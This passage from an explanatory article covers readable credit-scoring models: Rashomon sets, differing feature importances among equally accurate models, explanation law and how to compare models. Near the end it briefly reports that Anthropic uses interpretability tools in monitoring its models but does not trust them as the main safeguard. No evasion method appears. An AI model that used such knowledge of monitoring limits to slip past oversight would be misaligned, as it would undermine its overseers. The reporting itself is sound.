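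The study also removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and tested the models on that quarter. EBMs, symbolic regression and a neural network that adds up curves remained the top three, while decision trees fell in the ranking.

EBMs had a slight advantage for yes-or-no outcomes. Optimal trees from GOSDT were much smaller than ordinary decision trees and about as accurate, but took about 100 times longer to train. A lender that wants a small tree may consider this a minor drawback, since it trains the tree once and uses it for many decisions.

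### Equally accurate models can give different reasons

A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find a readable model, but it also makes that model's reasons less special. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose:

| Model | Outside risk estimate | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
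|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

These models were about equally accurate. Logistic regression and the additive model are both readable, but one relies heavily on how much revolving credit a person uses, while the other, by this measure, doesn't use it at all. The contrast is large, although shuffling can distort the exact figures when features overlap, as these probably do.

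A readable model can therefore show exactly how it reaches a decision, but other rules may fit the data equally well and decide some cases differently. In the noisy loan example, requiring a job and requiring low debt are each right 67.5% of the time, but an applicant with a job and high debt gets the loan only under the first rule. If the lender uses the second, the applicant can learn exactly which rule led to the refusal, but the rule's accuracy isn't a reason for choosing it over the other.

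Rudin and colleagues see this choice as an advantage. Programs such as TreeFARMS can list every small decision tree whose accuracy, after a penalty for size, is close to the best. One visual tool displayed 1,365 such trees for the COMPAS records so that people could look for one that fit what they knew about the subject. A lender could pick a model whose predicted risk never falls as debts rise, or the one that treats two groups most equally. A regulator could also use the list to check a lender's claim that no fairer model is as accurate. But a lender could misuse the choice by picking the model whose reasons look most acceptable, much as Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail rules left out race.

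An analyst can use the Rashomon Importance Distribution to learn which features matter in general, not just in one model. It resamples the data many times, finds the good models for each sample, and gives the range of each feature's importance across them. Rudin prefers such methods to inferring causes from a single model, however simple.

### What the law requires

Current law in the European Union and the United States gives people rights to explanations but does not require lenders to use readable models. In its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling, on the refused phone contract, the EU Court of Justice held that handing over the algorithm is not enough, so even a lender with a readable model may have to explain it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that significantly affect people and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It gives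 the people affected a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the United States, under the official commentary on Regulation B, a creditor's reasons for a refusal must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. A lender that takes its reasons from a poor surrogate could break that rule, while one with a short point score can read them directly from the score.

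### Comparing models on the problem at hand

A particular lender cannot learn from averages over dozens of datasets how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using a readable model. Rudin and colleagues recommend that the lender first train several opaque models to see how accurate they are, then try to match that accuracy with modern readable methods, starting with a sum of curves that uses few features. If people who know the subject find a fault in the resulting model, they can look through the Rashomon set for a better one.

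The choice of software affects whether a search finds an accurate readable model. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity partly because his simple models were linear models and decision trees grown with CART, his own greedy method. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many attempts on different samples. A lender that tries only CART may therefore wrongly conclude that no accurate small tree exists.

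If the lender already has an opaque model, the rebuilding test by Selbæk and Hammer can measure how well a sum of curves, one per feature, reproduces its predictions. A close match would suggest that the curves could replace the model. The lender can also use an opaque model to help build a readable one, as TabDistill does when it uses a foundation model to choose interactions for an EBM.

A readable model can also help people improve the data, a benefit that benchmarks with fixed datasets cannot measure. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included notes typed by dispatchers and records of underground equipment dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could understand the logistic regression models. Their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the question,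 which made the predictions more accurate.

A small measured loss of accuracy may therefore be worth accepting if experts will examine the model and correct its faults. The lender gains less from a readable model if nobody with relevant knowledge will read it. In the experiments on pricing flats by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, showing ordinary users a model's weights sometimes made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

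### When no readable replacement exists

Nobody has built a fully readable model that can do what a large language model does. Even Steerling-8B, which makes only its last step readable, scored about six percentage points below the average of similar-sized models. Analysing a large model after training has not produced a complete explanation either, and Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has found one difficult to achieve. The team is moving towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

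For many decisions, an organisation can still limit what the opaque model does. For example, a lender could use a language model to read an applicant's documents and record whether she has a steady job and low debt, then apply a published point score to those two facts. The language model could misread a document, but the applicant could check the recorded facts against her documents and work out the score herself, as with a concept bottleneck whose scores are all yes or no. This works only if a short list of facts contains most of the information needed for the decision. The lender can test that by comparing the point score's accuracy with that of a model given the full documents.
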